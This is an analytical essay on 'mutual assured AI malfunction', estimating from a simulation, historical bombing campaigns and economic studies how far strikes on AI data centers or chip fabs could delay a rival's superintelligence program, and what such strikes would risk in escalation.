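Strict enforcement of US export controls would keep China's compute small, so any loss of data centers would hurt China more. It would also push Chinese labs towards Huawei. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found this already happening, with Chinese companies benefiting from the restrictions. On paper, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the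 AI Chip Owners explorer*.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that Washington use the AI industry's dependence on the island to persuade Beijing that stability there matters. That argument weakens as Huawei chips replace Nvidia's in China. If Chinese labs ran entirely on Chinese chips while American labs still needed TSMC, an attack on Taiwan would set back China's AI program much less than it would today.

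## What do models of strikes on AI compute predict?

Even extensive attacks on AI compute would probably delay superintelligence by only one to five years, according to a 2026 simulation that seems to be the most detailed public one of such strikes. When the simulated attacks came during the last year before superintelligence, the delay never exceeded three years. These results depend heavily on how fast AI research could continue with few chips, which nobody has measured.

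### How the simulation works

The author first chose a target, the effective compute needed to train a model with a given level of capability. The capability levels come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. One is an AI that does AI research better than any human, and another is superintelligence. The delay is the extra time the rival needs to train such a model.

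The simulation then forecasts each country's compute. It takes world growth from Dean's April 2025 forecast, and national shares and site sizes mostly from Epoch AI's data. For China, the author started from about 14% of the world's AI compute, the same share that ChinaTalk's figures imply, then lowered it to 9% by the date of the attack, assuming that Washington would have partly shut off China's legal imports, smuggling and rentals abroad.

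A third component, also from the AI Futures Project, estimates how compute improves software, so in the model an attack on hardware also slows software progress. Finally, the author removed the destroyed chips from the forecast and compared the new date for each target with the original one.

Dean's forecast has held up well so far. It put the world's stock of AI compute at 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and the estimate for November, based on chip sales, is about 37 million. The forecast's software component is much harder to check because it covers a period in which AI systems do most of the research.

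The code is public, and readers can change the assumptions in an interactive version. David Abecassis and Adam Khoja, who disagree about mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), commented on the work.

### Data centers, supply chain or both

In modeled strikes, destroying 50% to 90% of a country's installed compute barely changed the date of superintelligence, because new chips arrived so fast that they soon more than replaced those destroyed. The formulas for chip stocks also predict this.

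Stopping chip production delayed superintelligence far more than attacking data centers did. The author assumed that losing the leading fabs and packaging plants would remove more than 90% of future compute for years, even if ASML and the memory makers were unharmed. The longest delay from stopping production was nearly ten times the longest from attacking data centers. If the longer delay fell within the overall range of one to five years, attacks on data centers alone delayed superintelligence by at most a little more than half a year.

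A supply attack had less effect the later it came in the project. The effect leveled off around the time powerful models would give a rival real evidence of danger, because by then the defender had installed most of the chips it needed.

Attacking data centers and chip production together added little to the longest delay, but it kept the attack effective until later in the project. A calculation with chips alone gives the same pattern. It assumes that the stock of chips would double every nine months without an attack. The attack destroys 90% of the stock. Deliveries continue for four months, then fall to a tenth of the plan for three years, after which production restarts at its old level.

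| Compute needed, compared with the stock on the day of the attack | Delay from losing data centers | Delay from losing chip production | Delay from losing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 7 months | None | 26 months |
| Four times | 3 months | 27 months | 32 months |
| Ten times | 1 month | 33 months | 34 months |

A project that needs only a few more chips can finish without the fabs, but if it also loses its existing chips, it has to replace them when almost none are available.

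In the most extreme scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of the existing compute and then 90% of what the defender adds each month, indefinitely. If chip production has also fallen by 90%, only about 1% of the planned new compute survives. This slows research much more than a single attack does, because a lab with a tenth of its chips can still run its best experiments but would have to give up many of them if it had only a hundredth. But the attacker would have to keep fighting for as long as it wanted the delay to last.

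The author concludes that attacks on compute could delay a determined rival but not stop it. Even the lesser attacks would require destroying several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country. The author considers a Chinese first strike on the United States almost infeasible, because China would have more targets to destroy, would be less able to reach them, and would lose some of its own chip supply.

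Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to gain some years, and the simulation suggests that a large enough attack could do that. The author doubts that those years would be of much use. The victim would probably move its AI program into protected facilities under military control, and would have a strong incentive to finish the program before the attacker could strike again.

### What happens if one lab gets the surviving chips

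The defender can make up for much of the loss by nationalizing its compute. In the simulation, the government gives the leading lab 90% of the country's surviving compute and 90% of everything built later. The lab stops serving customers, which had taken 37% of its compute, and uses all its chips for AI research and development. Nationalizing compute in the same month as a combined attack on data centers and chip production nearly cancels the delay from the attack.

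The figures for the end of 2025 help explain why. OpenAI then used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 15% of the estimated American total. If 37% of that served customers, OpenAI had about 9.5% of the country's compute for research and development. If an attack destroyed 90% of American compute and OpenAI got nine-tenths of the remainder for research, it would have 9% of the original total, almost as much as before.

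| Share of national compute destroyed | Leading lab's research compute after centralization, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 times |
| 50% | 4.7 times |
| None, but chip production stops | 9.4 times |

In the last case, the attack would give the leading lab about 29 months' worth of growth at once. The author calls such a strike involuntary industrial policy. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow the United States might frighten Washington into giving one lab more compute than it would otherwise have had.

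Centralization would probably help less in practice than it does in the simulation. A government could not move every cloud customer and link scattered chips in a month. Other labs would also lose the compute they use for research, some of which might have produced ideas the leader needed.

The timing of nationalization matters even more. If the defender gave its best lab most of the country's chips before the attack, it can't gain from doing so again, and the attack causes nearly its full delay. The simulated offset is therefore largest for a defender that leaves its AI industry alone until it is attacked, but the author expects the fears that lead one state to attack to lead the other to nationalize.

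### Which way the assumptions push the result

The simulation makes several assumptions in the attacker's favor and others in the defender's, so its errors partly cancel out.

| Assumption | What might happen instead | Effect on the predicted delay |
|---|---|---|
| The defender pays to keep construction on schedule | Investors withdraw and the government does not replace them | Longer |
| Software improves very fast as AI takes over research | Progress depends more on chips or on human ideas | Longer |
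| Chip production stays more than 90% down for years | Surviving fabs switch to AI chips, or rebuilding goes faster | Shorter |
| Memory makers and ASML are unharmed | The war reaches them too | Longer |
| The attacker destroys the chosen share of compute | Some strikes fail | Shorter |
| Compute stays concentrated at large sites | Developers spread it out | Shorter |

The investment assumption matters most for attacks on data centers alone. In the earlier example of a country that lost 90% of its chips, halving later deliveries raised the delay in reaching ten times the old stock from one month to nine or ten months. The Gulf strikes did not cause a comparable fall in worldwide investment, but they hit very little of the industry. The author acknowledges that an attack would probably scare off private investors and treats the results as the case in which the defender spends whatever it takes.

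Substitutes matter more for an attack on chip production. In the earlier example of a fab loss, output from surviving fabs could halve the delay in doubling the stock.

The simulation's assumption that strikes succeed probably favors the attacker more than any of its other assumptions. It takes the share of compute destroyed as given, regardless of how many sites must be hit, and the author's count of several dozen targets relies on databases that mostly cover large sites. The 86 data centers in Epoch AI's database hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute. To destroy 90% of a country's chips, an attacker would probably also have to find many smaller sites that no public database lists. The delays for a 90% loss are therefore better read as an upper limit on what a single attack on data centers could achieve.

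China's share of the world's compute matters less. If it were 14% at the time of the attack instead of 9%, China would already own more of the chips it needed, so it would lose more time from an attack on its data centers and less from an attack on its suppliers.

### How much research could continue with few chips

The assumption about software progress is the hardest to judge because fast progress could help either side. Better algorithms let the defender do more with its remaining chips. But if AI systems are doing the research, losing chips also reduces the amount of research the defender can do.

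Suppose a project has one year of research left when it is attacked, and had planned to double its stock of chips every nine months. The table leaves out centralization and any shortage of chips for the final training run.

| Research pace with a tenth of the planned chips | Delay if 90% of installed chips are destroyed | Delay if deliveries fall to a tenth after four months |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | None |
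| About a third of the planned pace | 5 months | 1 month |
| A tenth of the planned pace | 9 months | 3–4 months |

This late in a project, losing data centers causes a longer delay than losing fabs, unless research can continue at full pace with few chips. Both delays are well below the simulation's three-year limit, which also covers combined and repeated attacks.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after an AI company fully automates its research. The guess is for a company going as fast as it can, presumably with its chips intact. Two months of growth at that pace could make up for losing 90% of a project's chips. But if research slowed in proportion to the chips lost, and the company replaced none of them, the same millionfold gain would take ten years.

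### Other estimates

Other writers have estimated how much of a time lead a compute advantage provides, which is a rough guide to how far losing compute would set a program back. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which gives it a lead of about one to two years. Transformer put the actual American lead at about seven months, and recent growth in effective compute implies a little over eight. Using Redwood Research's guess for automated research gives two months.

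These figures are for a gap that stays tenfold. A country that lost 90% of its chips would start with a gap that large, but would narrow it every month if deliveries continued. An attack on data centers alone might therefore cause only a short delay, even if the estimate of one to two years is correct.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that strikes on AI compute will eventually stop working, because better algorithms, better chips and training spread across many sites will let developers push AI beyond the current frontier without big data centers. That seems plausible in the long run, but the largest projects are still getting bigger. A lab that can match today's best model on a small cluster may still be far behind a rival with a large one. The argument is therefore stronger against using strikes to enforce an indefinite ban than against using them to delay a rival by a year or two.

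Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated probabilities instead of simulating damage. Delaney assumed the United States was the leader and China the possible saboteur, and split the case for MAIM into three steps.

| Step | Delaney's probability, if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
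| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But the second step already includes a six-month delay, so by Delaney's numbers, the chance that sabotage causes such a delay is 70% times 60%, or 42%, whether or not the United States then backs down.

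Delaney's 42% covers all forms of sabotage, beginning with cyberattacks, and Delaney considers the more violent forms much less likely. The probability that physical strikes delay American AI by six months must therefore be lower, perhaps much lower. The simulation's estimate is not the probability that bombing data centers would work either. Delaney also mentored the simulation's author, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

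The probabilities are one person's judgments. Raising each by ten percentage points would bring their product to 39%, and lowering each by ten points would bring it to 15%. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI model will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might not see the threat in time. It might also expect to copy American advances quickly enough to avoid falling far behind. On the other hand, Delaney expects the American public to care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China.

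Wildeford is more pessimistic in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line, and AI development has no equally obvious one. Delaney agrees that the line is blurred but thinks an uncertain threat can still deter, as when Russia can't be sure which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft. They disagree about whether a state would attack and how its rival would respond, which the simulation does not try to predict.

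## Did past bombing campaigns deliver the delays that were predicted?

Allied planners in the Second World War predicted the effects of bombing Germany's oil industry roughly correctly, but they were badly wrong about its ball-bearing plants. Historians still disagree about whether Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor slowed or accelerated Iraq's pursuit of a nuclear bomb. After the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear program, official estimates of the delay ranged from months to many years, and international inspectors have still not seen the damage.

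The simulation of strikes on AI compute required assumptions about how much damage an attack would do and how the victim would respond. These four campaigns show how such assumptions can be wrong, though they are a small sample.

### German ball bearings, 1943–44

Bearings let machine parts turn with little friction, and Germany needed them for almost every tank, truck and aircraft. Factories around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. In March 1943, a committee of American analysts ranked bearings second among possible targets, behind aircraft factories. According to the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the analysts believed Germany had no stocks and that shortages would begin within a month. The Combined Chiefs of Staff's *Plan for Combined Bomber Offensive from the United Kingdom* (1943) expected the attacks to eliminate 76% of production,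 with "immediate and critical repercussions" for nearly all modern weapons.

Arthur Harris, who led Britain's bombers, dismissed ball bearings and other supposed bottlenecks as "panacea targets". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* suggests that he did so mostly because he wanted to keep bombing cities.

American bombers first attacked Schweinfurt on August 17, 1943. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), whose staff examined German factories and company records, found that the town's bearing output in September was 35% of its previous level. If Schweinfurt made half of Germany's bearings, the country had lost about a third of its production, far less than the plan required. A second raid on October 14 again caused severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers and did not attack the town again for four months.

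Germany used the pause to put one official in charge of the recovery, with unlimited priority for workers and materials, and to spread production over more places. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing. Many machines still worked even where the factory around them had collapsed. Germany also imported bearings from Sweden and had substantial stocks, which the analysts had ruled out. By autumn 1944, production was back at its old level despite further raids. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production.

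Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, said after the war that continuous attacks on bearing factories would have stopped arms production completely within four months. He knew the industry well, but he was describing a campaign that never happened, and the Germans' success at improvising is a reason to doubt his estimate.

The aircraft industry recovered even faster. In the last week of February 1944, the Allies began their heaviest attacks on it, yet the German air force accepted more new planes in March than in January. The factories had a lot of unused capacity.

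### German oil, 1944–45

Thirteen plants that made synthetic fuel from coal were Germany's main source of oil and supplied nearly all its aviation gasoline. The American analysts ranked oil only third on their list because they thought spare refineries would make up for some of the loss. But they estimated that if the synthetic fuel plants were destroyed, stocks and substitutes could delay the full effect by no more than four months.

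The attacks began on May 12, 1944. According to the Survey, the plants' output fell from 316,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Germany's fuel stocks lasted about six months. The analysts' forecast was good, considering that they had made it more than a year before the campaign. In December, the German army launched an offensive without enough fuel to finish it and counted on capturing Allied supplies.

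Germany tried the approach that had worked for bearings. It appointed another official with overriding priority and assigned up to 350,000 men to repair, rebuild and disperse the plants. Repairs were remarkably quick, as the record of Leuna, the largest plant, shows.

| Attack on Leuna, 1944 | Production restarted | Output reached before the next major attack |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | After about 10 days | Partial |
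| May 28 | After 6 days | 75% of capacity |
| July 7 | After 2 days | 53% |
| July 20 | After 3 days | 35% |
| Seven attacks, July 28 to October 7 | 7 days after the last one | 28% |

The Allies attacked Leuna 22 times. German workers reportedly had a saying, "Today we have finished rebuilding the plants and tomorrow the bombers will come again." Leuna's output averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war.

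Oil differed from bearings partly because of how Germany made and used it. A synthetic fuel plant was huge and interconnected, so the Germans could not easily divide it among small workshops. They had also not finished their underground plants when the war ended. Aircraft burned the fuel every day, and the Germans could not redesign them to fly without it.

But the attackers had also become much stronger. By spring 1944 they had worn down the German fighter force, and in the second half of 1944 they dropped more than three times as many bombs on Germany as in all of 1943. Leuna alone received about 18,000 tons, one and a half times as much as the whole bearing industry did. In August 1944, Soviet troops also occupied Romania, Germany's main foreign source of oil. Nobody knows how the bearing industry would have held up under attacks as heavy and persistent as those on oil.

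The oil campaign also did damage that the planners had not foreseen. The bombed plants made much of Germany's nitrogen, an ingredient of explosives, and monthly nitrogen output fell from 75,000 tons to about 20,000 by the end of 1944. The analysts had studied nitrogen separately and rejected it as a target because they did not realize how closely the oil and nitrogen industries were connected.

### Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981

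In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor Iraq had bought from France. Israel was convinced the reactor served a secret weapons program. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* points out that the raid destroyed the reactor but could be considered a strategic failure if the aim was to make Israel safer over the long term.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons program. Until then, Iraq's nuclear work had lacked direction and political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best", according to a summary of her research in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. The reactor was also poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and Iraq would probably have lost its supply of nuclear fuel if it had tried. After the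 raid, Iraq took a slower technical route but pursued a bomb with much more determination. It was close to succeeding when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the program.

Defenders of the raid emphasize the slower route. They can also point out that, before 1981, Saddam Hussein had talked privately about wanting a bomb. If he would have sought one anyway, a working reactor would have given his scientists experience and perhaps a second way to get the material, and the raid delayed him in a way that later proved valuable.

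The two sides agree on most of what happened after the raid but disagree about what Iraq would have done without it. Braut-Hegghammer has the better evidence about the state of the program in 1981, but no archive can show what Saddam would have decided in 1985 without the raid. Iraq still had no bomb ten years after the raid, but on her account the raid did little to cause this, because Iraq had no serious weapons program to delay.

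The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding costs too much. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. The brief presents this as a plausible hypothesis, but there are few cases to test it on. As of 2011, it counted only three limited attacks of this kind, in Iraq, Syria and wartime Norway.

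### Iran's nuclear program, 2025–26

In June 2025, Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days, and the United States joined in. President Trump claimed "total obliteration". Days later, a leaked assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at only months. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* notes that this was an early, low-confidence judgment based on limited information. In July, a Pentagon spokesman estimated the setback at one to two years. Israel's atomic energy commission had already estimated it at many years.

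Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives later American estimates. Before the strikes, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb within three to six months of deciding to. Afterwards, they thought it would need nine months to a year. By these estimates, the strikes added about six months, which is much closer to the leaked assessment than to the public claims.

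The estimates differed partly because the officials who spoke of years were in effect estimating how long the plants would take to rebuild, while US intelligence was estimating the delay to a single weapon. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, and rebuilding those might well take years. But Iran could make one bomb without rebuilding everything, provided it still had its enriched uranium. CSIS estimated that Iran might need one to three months to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb if it could still reach its stockpile and had spare centrifuges. If the more highly enriched part of the stockpile was destroyed or buried, it might need at least six to 12 months.

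The stockpile's condition remains unknown. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, has been unable to verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran had still not let inspectors into any of the sites bombed in 2025. The agency also doesn't know exactly where another enrichment plant is. Iran declared that plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. On November 19, 2026, the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

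Two months into a new war that began on February 28, 2026, US intelligence still estimated that Iran was nine months to a year from a bomb, little changed from before the war. This is weak evidence that repeated strikes don't work, because the American attacks in those months concentrated on conventional forces. Israel did hit several important nuclear facilities, however. It has also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, and their deaths might have set the program back further than the estimates suggest.

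The war doesn't seem to have changed the Iranian government's mind either. In July, American intelligence analysts thought the continuing strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). By September, a new report had raised alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site that Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike (Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026)). Iran denies that it wants a bomb, and as long as it doesn't try to build one, nobody can check whether the nine-month estimate was right.

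### Stocks and substitutes

The analysts' worst mistake about bearings was to assume that Germany had no stocks. The makers of AI chips have about a month's stocks at most, so in this respect chip production resembles German oil more than German bearings.

But Germany's air force was grounded within months of the collapse in fuel production because aircraft use up their fuel. Chips keep working for years, so a rival that lost its fabs could continue its AI program on the chips it had already installed. Those chips play much the same role as Iran's existing stock of enriched uranium. An estimate of the delay based only on the destroyed factories will therefore be too high.

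Planners also tend to overestimate how much a rival needs. In 1942, American air force analysts asked railway experts how much of the US rail system the country could lose and still supply its armies. The experts replied that the railways were already strained, so any loss would be serious. Further study found that the country could lose almost a third of the system without harming the war effort, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. AI companies complain of shortages too, but their complaints are a poor guide to how much an attack would slow them, because the companies could stop serving some customers and drop their least promising experiments.

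Losing Taiwan's fabs would leave an AI developer much less room to improvise than Germany had after the bombing of Schweinfurt's ball-bearing plants. German engineers could often use another type of bearing, but an AI developer can't do without processors and memory.

The analysts also wrongly assumed that German industry worked much like American industry. German manufacturers had large reserves of machine tools, for example. American estimates of China's resilience could go wrong in the same way, since Chinese companies have stockpiled memory and smuggled in chips in quantities outsiders can only guess at.

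### Repetition

A single attack on Leuna stopped production for two to ten days. The loss lasted only because the attacks were constantly repeated, just as Ukraine's power capacity has stayed low because Russia keeps attacking it. Data centers take much longer to rebuild than Leuna took to repair, but a lab can rent another cluster within a month or two. An attacker who wanted a long delay would therefore probably have to strike again.

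Replacing a fab takes years, so one successful attack might achieve what took 22 attacks at Leuna. The attacker would still have to stop the rival from finishing other fabs already under construction.

The Allies could keep bombing Leuna because they were already fighting a total war. A state that hoped to delay an AI program with one limited strike would have to either accept a short delay or start a long war.

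The Allies also couldn't measure most of the results of their bombing until they captured Germany's records. The American analysts had refused to predict when bombing would make an invasion possible, because they didn't know how many bombers they would have or how accurate the bombing would be. At Schweinfurt, the bombing did much less damage than planned, even before German ingenuity reduced its effect.

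### Expertise and resolve

David Albright, a former nuclear inspector quoted by Arab News, says bombs can destroy practical know-how but not knowledge. AI research depends mostly on knowledge that would survive the loss of hardware. Chipmaking depends more on know-how, and most of TSMC's engineers work in Taiwan. If war scattered them, a rebuilt fab would take longer to reach full output than expected from its construction schedule.

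A victim's resolve is harder to predict than its repair times. Stokes doubts that China's AI community is mainly pursuing AGI. If that is right, a strike could give Beijing a goal it didn't have before, as Braut-Hegghammer believes happened in Iraq. The United States and China are both at the advanced end of Braut-Hegghammer's scale, where an attack is most likely to speed up the program. Something similar happened in the simulation when the victim's government gave its leading lab most of the surviving chips.

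Iraq was more determined to build a bomb after the bombing, but it still took ten years to get close to one. An attacker who needed a delay of only two years might accept a more determined rival afterwards. But a government could redirect existing AI chips to one lab much faster than Iraq could build a nuclear industry.

An attack could also make the rival harder to monitor. Bombing ended the inspectors' access to Iran's enrichment plants, and according to the Belfer Center brief, strikes can drive a program underground while giving outsiders a false sense of security. After an attack on AI facilities, a government might stop companies from releasing models that outsiders can test, and the attacker would then be less able to estimate how much time it had gained.

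### Hardware that keeps improving

The most serious difference between all four cases and an AI program is how fast AI hardware improves. Germany needed much the same bearings in 1944 as in 1943, so the industry had recovered when production returned to its old level after about a year. If an AI program's compute would otherwise have doubled every nine months, returning to its old level after a year would leave it with only 40% of the compute it had planned.

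This makes the loss from an attack on fabs worse than the wartime examples suggest. Engineers could fully repair a fab and the AI program could still be years behind its plan.

Improvements in hardware would partly offset the damage from an attack on data centers, an advantage Germany did not have when it repaired its oil plants. Each watt supports more compute every year, so on recent trends, a site rebuilt after 18 months with the same electricity supply would have about 1.7 times the compute of the one it replaced.

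The amount of compute a program needs also changes over time, whereas the amount of weapon-grade uranium needed for a nuclear weapon stays at roughly 25 kilograms. If better software kept cutting the compute needed for a given AI capability to a sixth each year, a program stuck with a tenth of the chips it needed could reach its goal about 15 months later without any new chips. The wait would be longer if the chip shortage also slowed software research.

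## What would each kind of attack risk in escalation, law and economic harm?

An attack on one remote data center would carry the lowest risk, but it would barely delay a national AI program. An attacker would probably have to destroy dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country to delay the program by several months, and that country could easily take the attack for the start of a major war. There are far fewer leading-edge chip fabs, but most are in Taiwan, and losing them would badly damage the world economy, including the attacker's.

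| Target | Whose territory | Sites to hit for a useful delay | Harm to other people | Likely escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large data center | The rival's | One, to delay a single training run | Few deaths, some lost services | Limited retaliation |
| Most of a country's AI compute | Mostly the rival's | Dozens to hundreds | Widespread loss of online services | Major war |
| Regional power grids | The rival's | Many, repeatedly | Long blackouts, with deaths in winter | Major war |
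| Leading-edge fabs | Mostly Taiwan's | Far fewer than for compute | Thousands of workers in danger, a world recession | War over Taiwan |
| Lithography and memory makers | Dutch, German or South Korean | Few | Workers in danger, a worldwide chip shortage | War with American allies |

### Attacks on the rival's own soil

A finished data center needs few staff, so an attack on one in open country might kill very few people, but a site that is still expanding can have thousands of construction workers. The harm to customers depends on what else the building is used for. A cluster used only for training has few outside customers, unlike the cloud sites hit in the Gulf.

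A government that lost one data center could respond with sanctions, a cyberattack or a strike on a similar site. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller thinks limited attacks below some threshold would carry little risk of a nuclear response. But neither side can be certain in advance where that threshold is. He adds that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. Sabotage is easier to deny, but attacks small enough to hide may achieve less.

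An attacker would have to destroy many data centers to cause a useful delay. The 86 in Epoch AI's database hold about 46% of the world's AI compute, and the United States has about 72% of that world total. Destroying half of American compute would therefore take about 67 sites of average size, or 40 to 100 given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate. An attacker who hit only the largest sites would need to destroy fewer. Destroying 90% would take about 120 average sites, and in practice probably several hundred, because most sites outside the database are smaller.

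China has much less compute, but one of its largest campuses holds only about 3% of it, so an attacker would have to hit at least 17 sites of that size to destroy half. Chinese companies also rent a lot of compute abroad, which an attacker could destroy only by bombing a third country.

The victim of such an attack would see dozens of strikes across its territory and would not know whether more were coming. It might reasonably assume that its air defenses and government were next. China could also mistake the attack for an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces, because it has built hundreds of missile silos in its northern and western interior and has been steering data centers inland too. Chinese commanders might have only minutes to judge what the attacker was aiming at.

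China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States has not, and its 2018 nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to severe non-nuclear attacks, including attacks on civilian infrastructure. Wildeford and Delaney point out that even a cyberattack on an American AI project could risk a nuclear response, and a missile strike on a data center would probably carry a greater risk.

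The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter an attack. A state that is losing the AI race might gladly give up its own data centers if its rival lost better ones, a trade Mueller compares to giving up a rook for a queen in chess. The leading state would therefore have to threaten something worse than a strike on the other side's AI industry, which makes any exchange harder to contain.

Attacks on the power supply leave the chips intact but still risk escalation, because a long stoppage requires wide damage to the grid. The same grid supplies military bases and communications, so the victim could mistake the attack for preparation for an invasion.

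### Why Taiwan's fabs are the extreme case

Leading-edge fabs take three to five years to replace. A few companies run nearly all of them, so an attacker would need to hit far fewer sites than in a campaign against data centers. But attacking the fabs that supply American AI developers would mean attacking Taiwan.

A Chinese attack on Taiwan's chip fabs would probably start the war over the island that both governments have spent decades preparing for. Washington deliberately leaves open whether it would defend Taiwan. If the United States attacked the fabs, it would be bombing a partner to destroy its own main source of AI chips, and China depends on the same fabs.

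In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion. The estimate assumes that China invades and the United States is drawn into a local conflict. In that scenario, Taiwan's chip exports stop, fighting disrupts shipping, China and the West restrict trade with each other, and financial markets fall. Its other scenario is a year-long blockade that cuts Taiwan off from world trade.

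| Loss of GDP in the first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | 10.2% | 5% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.2% |
| China | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.7% | 3.3% |

In the war scenario, the United States would lose about $2 trillion, enough to build roughly 50 one-gigawatt AI data centers. China would lose two and a half times as large a share of its economy as the United States would.

These figures cover a whole war, and only part of the loss comes from missing chips. An earlier Rhodium Group study, from December 2022, comes closer to the cost of losing the fabs alone. It estimated that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or any military response. Companies that depend on Taiwanese chips could lose up to $1.6 trillion of that in revenue each year. Lost revenue differs from lost GDP because it counts a chip again in the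 price of every product that contains it. Even so, $1.6 trillion is more than the world spends each year on AI chips and data centers.

Both estimates predate most of the AI boom. AI companies now spend far more on Taiwanese chips, and stock markets depend more on those companies, so the same shock would probably cost more today. TSMC's first Arizona fab would reduce the damage only slightly. Destroying the fabs would cause chip shortages lasting years, whereas a blockade could end with the fabs intact.

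The main lithography and memory makers outside the United States are in allied countries, so China would risk war with the United States by attacking them, even if it hit no American facilities.

An American attack on China's own chip factories would avoid Taiwan, and it could delay China's AI program for a very long time if imports were also blocked. But it would be an attack on the Chinese mainland. Chinese fabs also make large numbers of simpler chips for cars and appliances, so foreign manufacturers would suffer too if the damage spread to that production.

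### Would a rival believe the threat?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) can deter a rival only if the rival believes the threat of sabotage. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argued in March 2025 that the threat is not believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats their main objection, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war.

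Mazarr's estimate of "hundreds" of sites is about right for destroying nearly all American compute. The simulation of strikes on AI compute counted only several dozen, which is about the number needed to destroy half. But destroying installed chips caused little delay in the simulation, so an attacker who wanted a long delay would have to hit chip production or keep attacking data centers, which makes the threat less credible.

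Rehman and colleagues also argued that a threat might not work even if the rival believed it. A state that halts its AI program loses about as much as if the program were destroyed, so it may as well continue and hope that the attack never comes or fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat should apply mainly to an intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research. The rival could then obey and still develop AI by slower methods. This is a good answer, but the narrower threat makes violations harder to detect, because the same chips in the same building can do both permitted and forbidden research.

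Critics doubt that states could agree on what should trigger an attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, lists a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond among the conditions for deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI progresses gradually, so a state can advance in steps too small to justify a war. They also observe that most people regard training AI as a normal activity but firing missiles at data centers as an outrage.

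Hendrycks and Khoja expect this attitude to change as governments grasp the danger, and they think a precise line is unnecessary. They note that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has used one to take down the American power grid. But everyone can see a blackout, while full automation of AI research would happen inside a company's computers, and even its managers might disagree about when it had begun.

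AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways to misjudge a rival. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and think it was about to build superintelligence, or they might overlook a new algorithm because they were counting chips. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior American officials even though they were watching Chinese AI closely.

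Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but a government that has publicly promised to attack is less able to wait for better evidence, so its mistakes are more likely to start a war.

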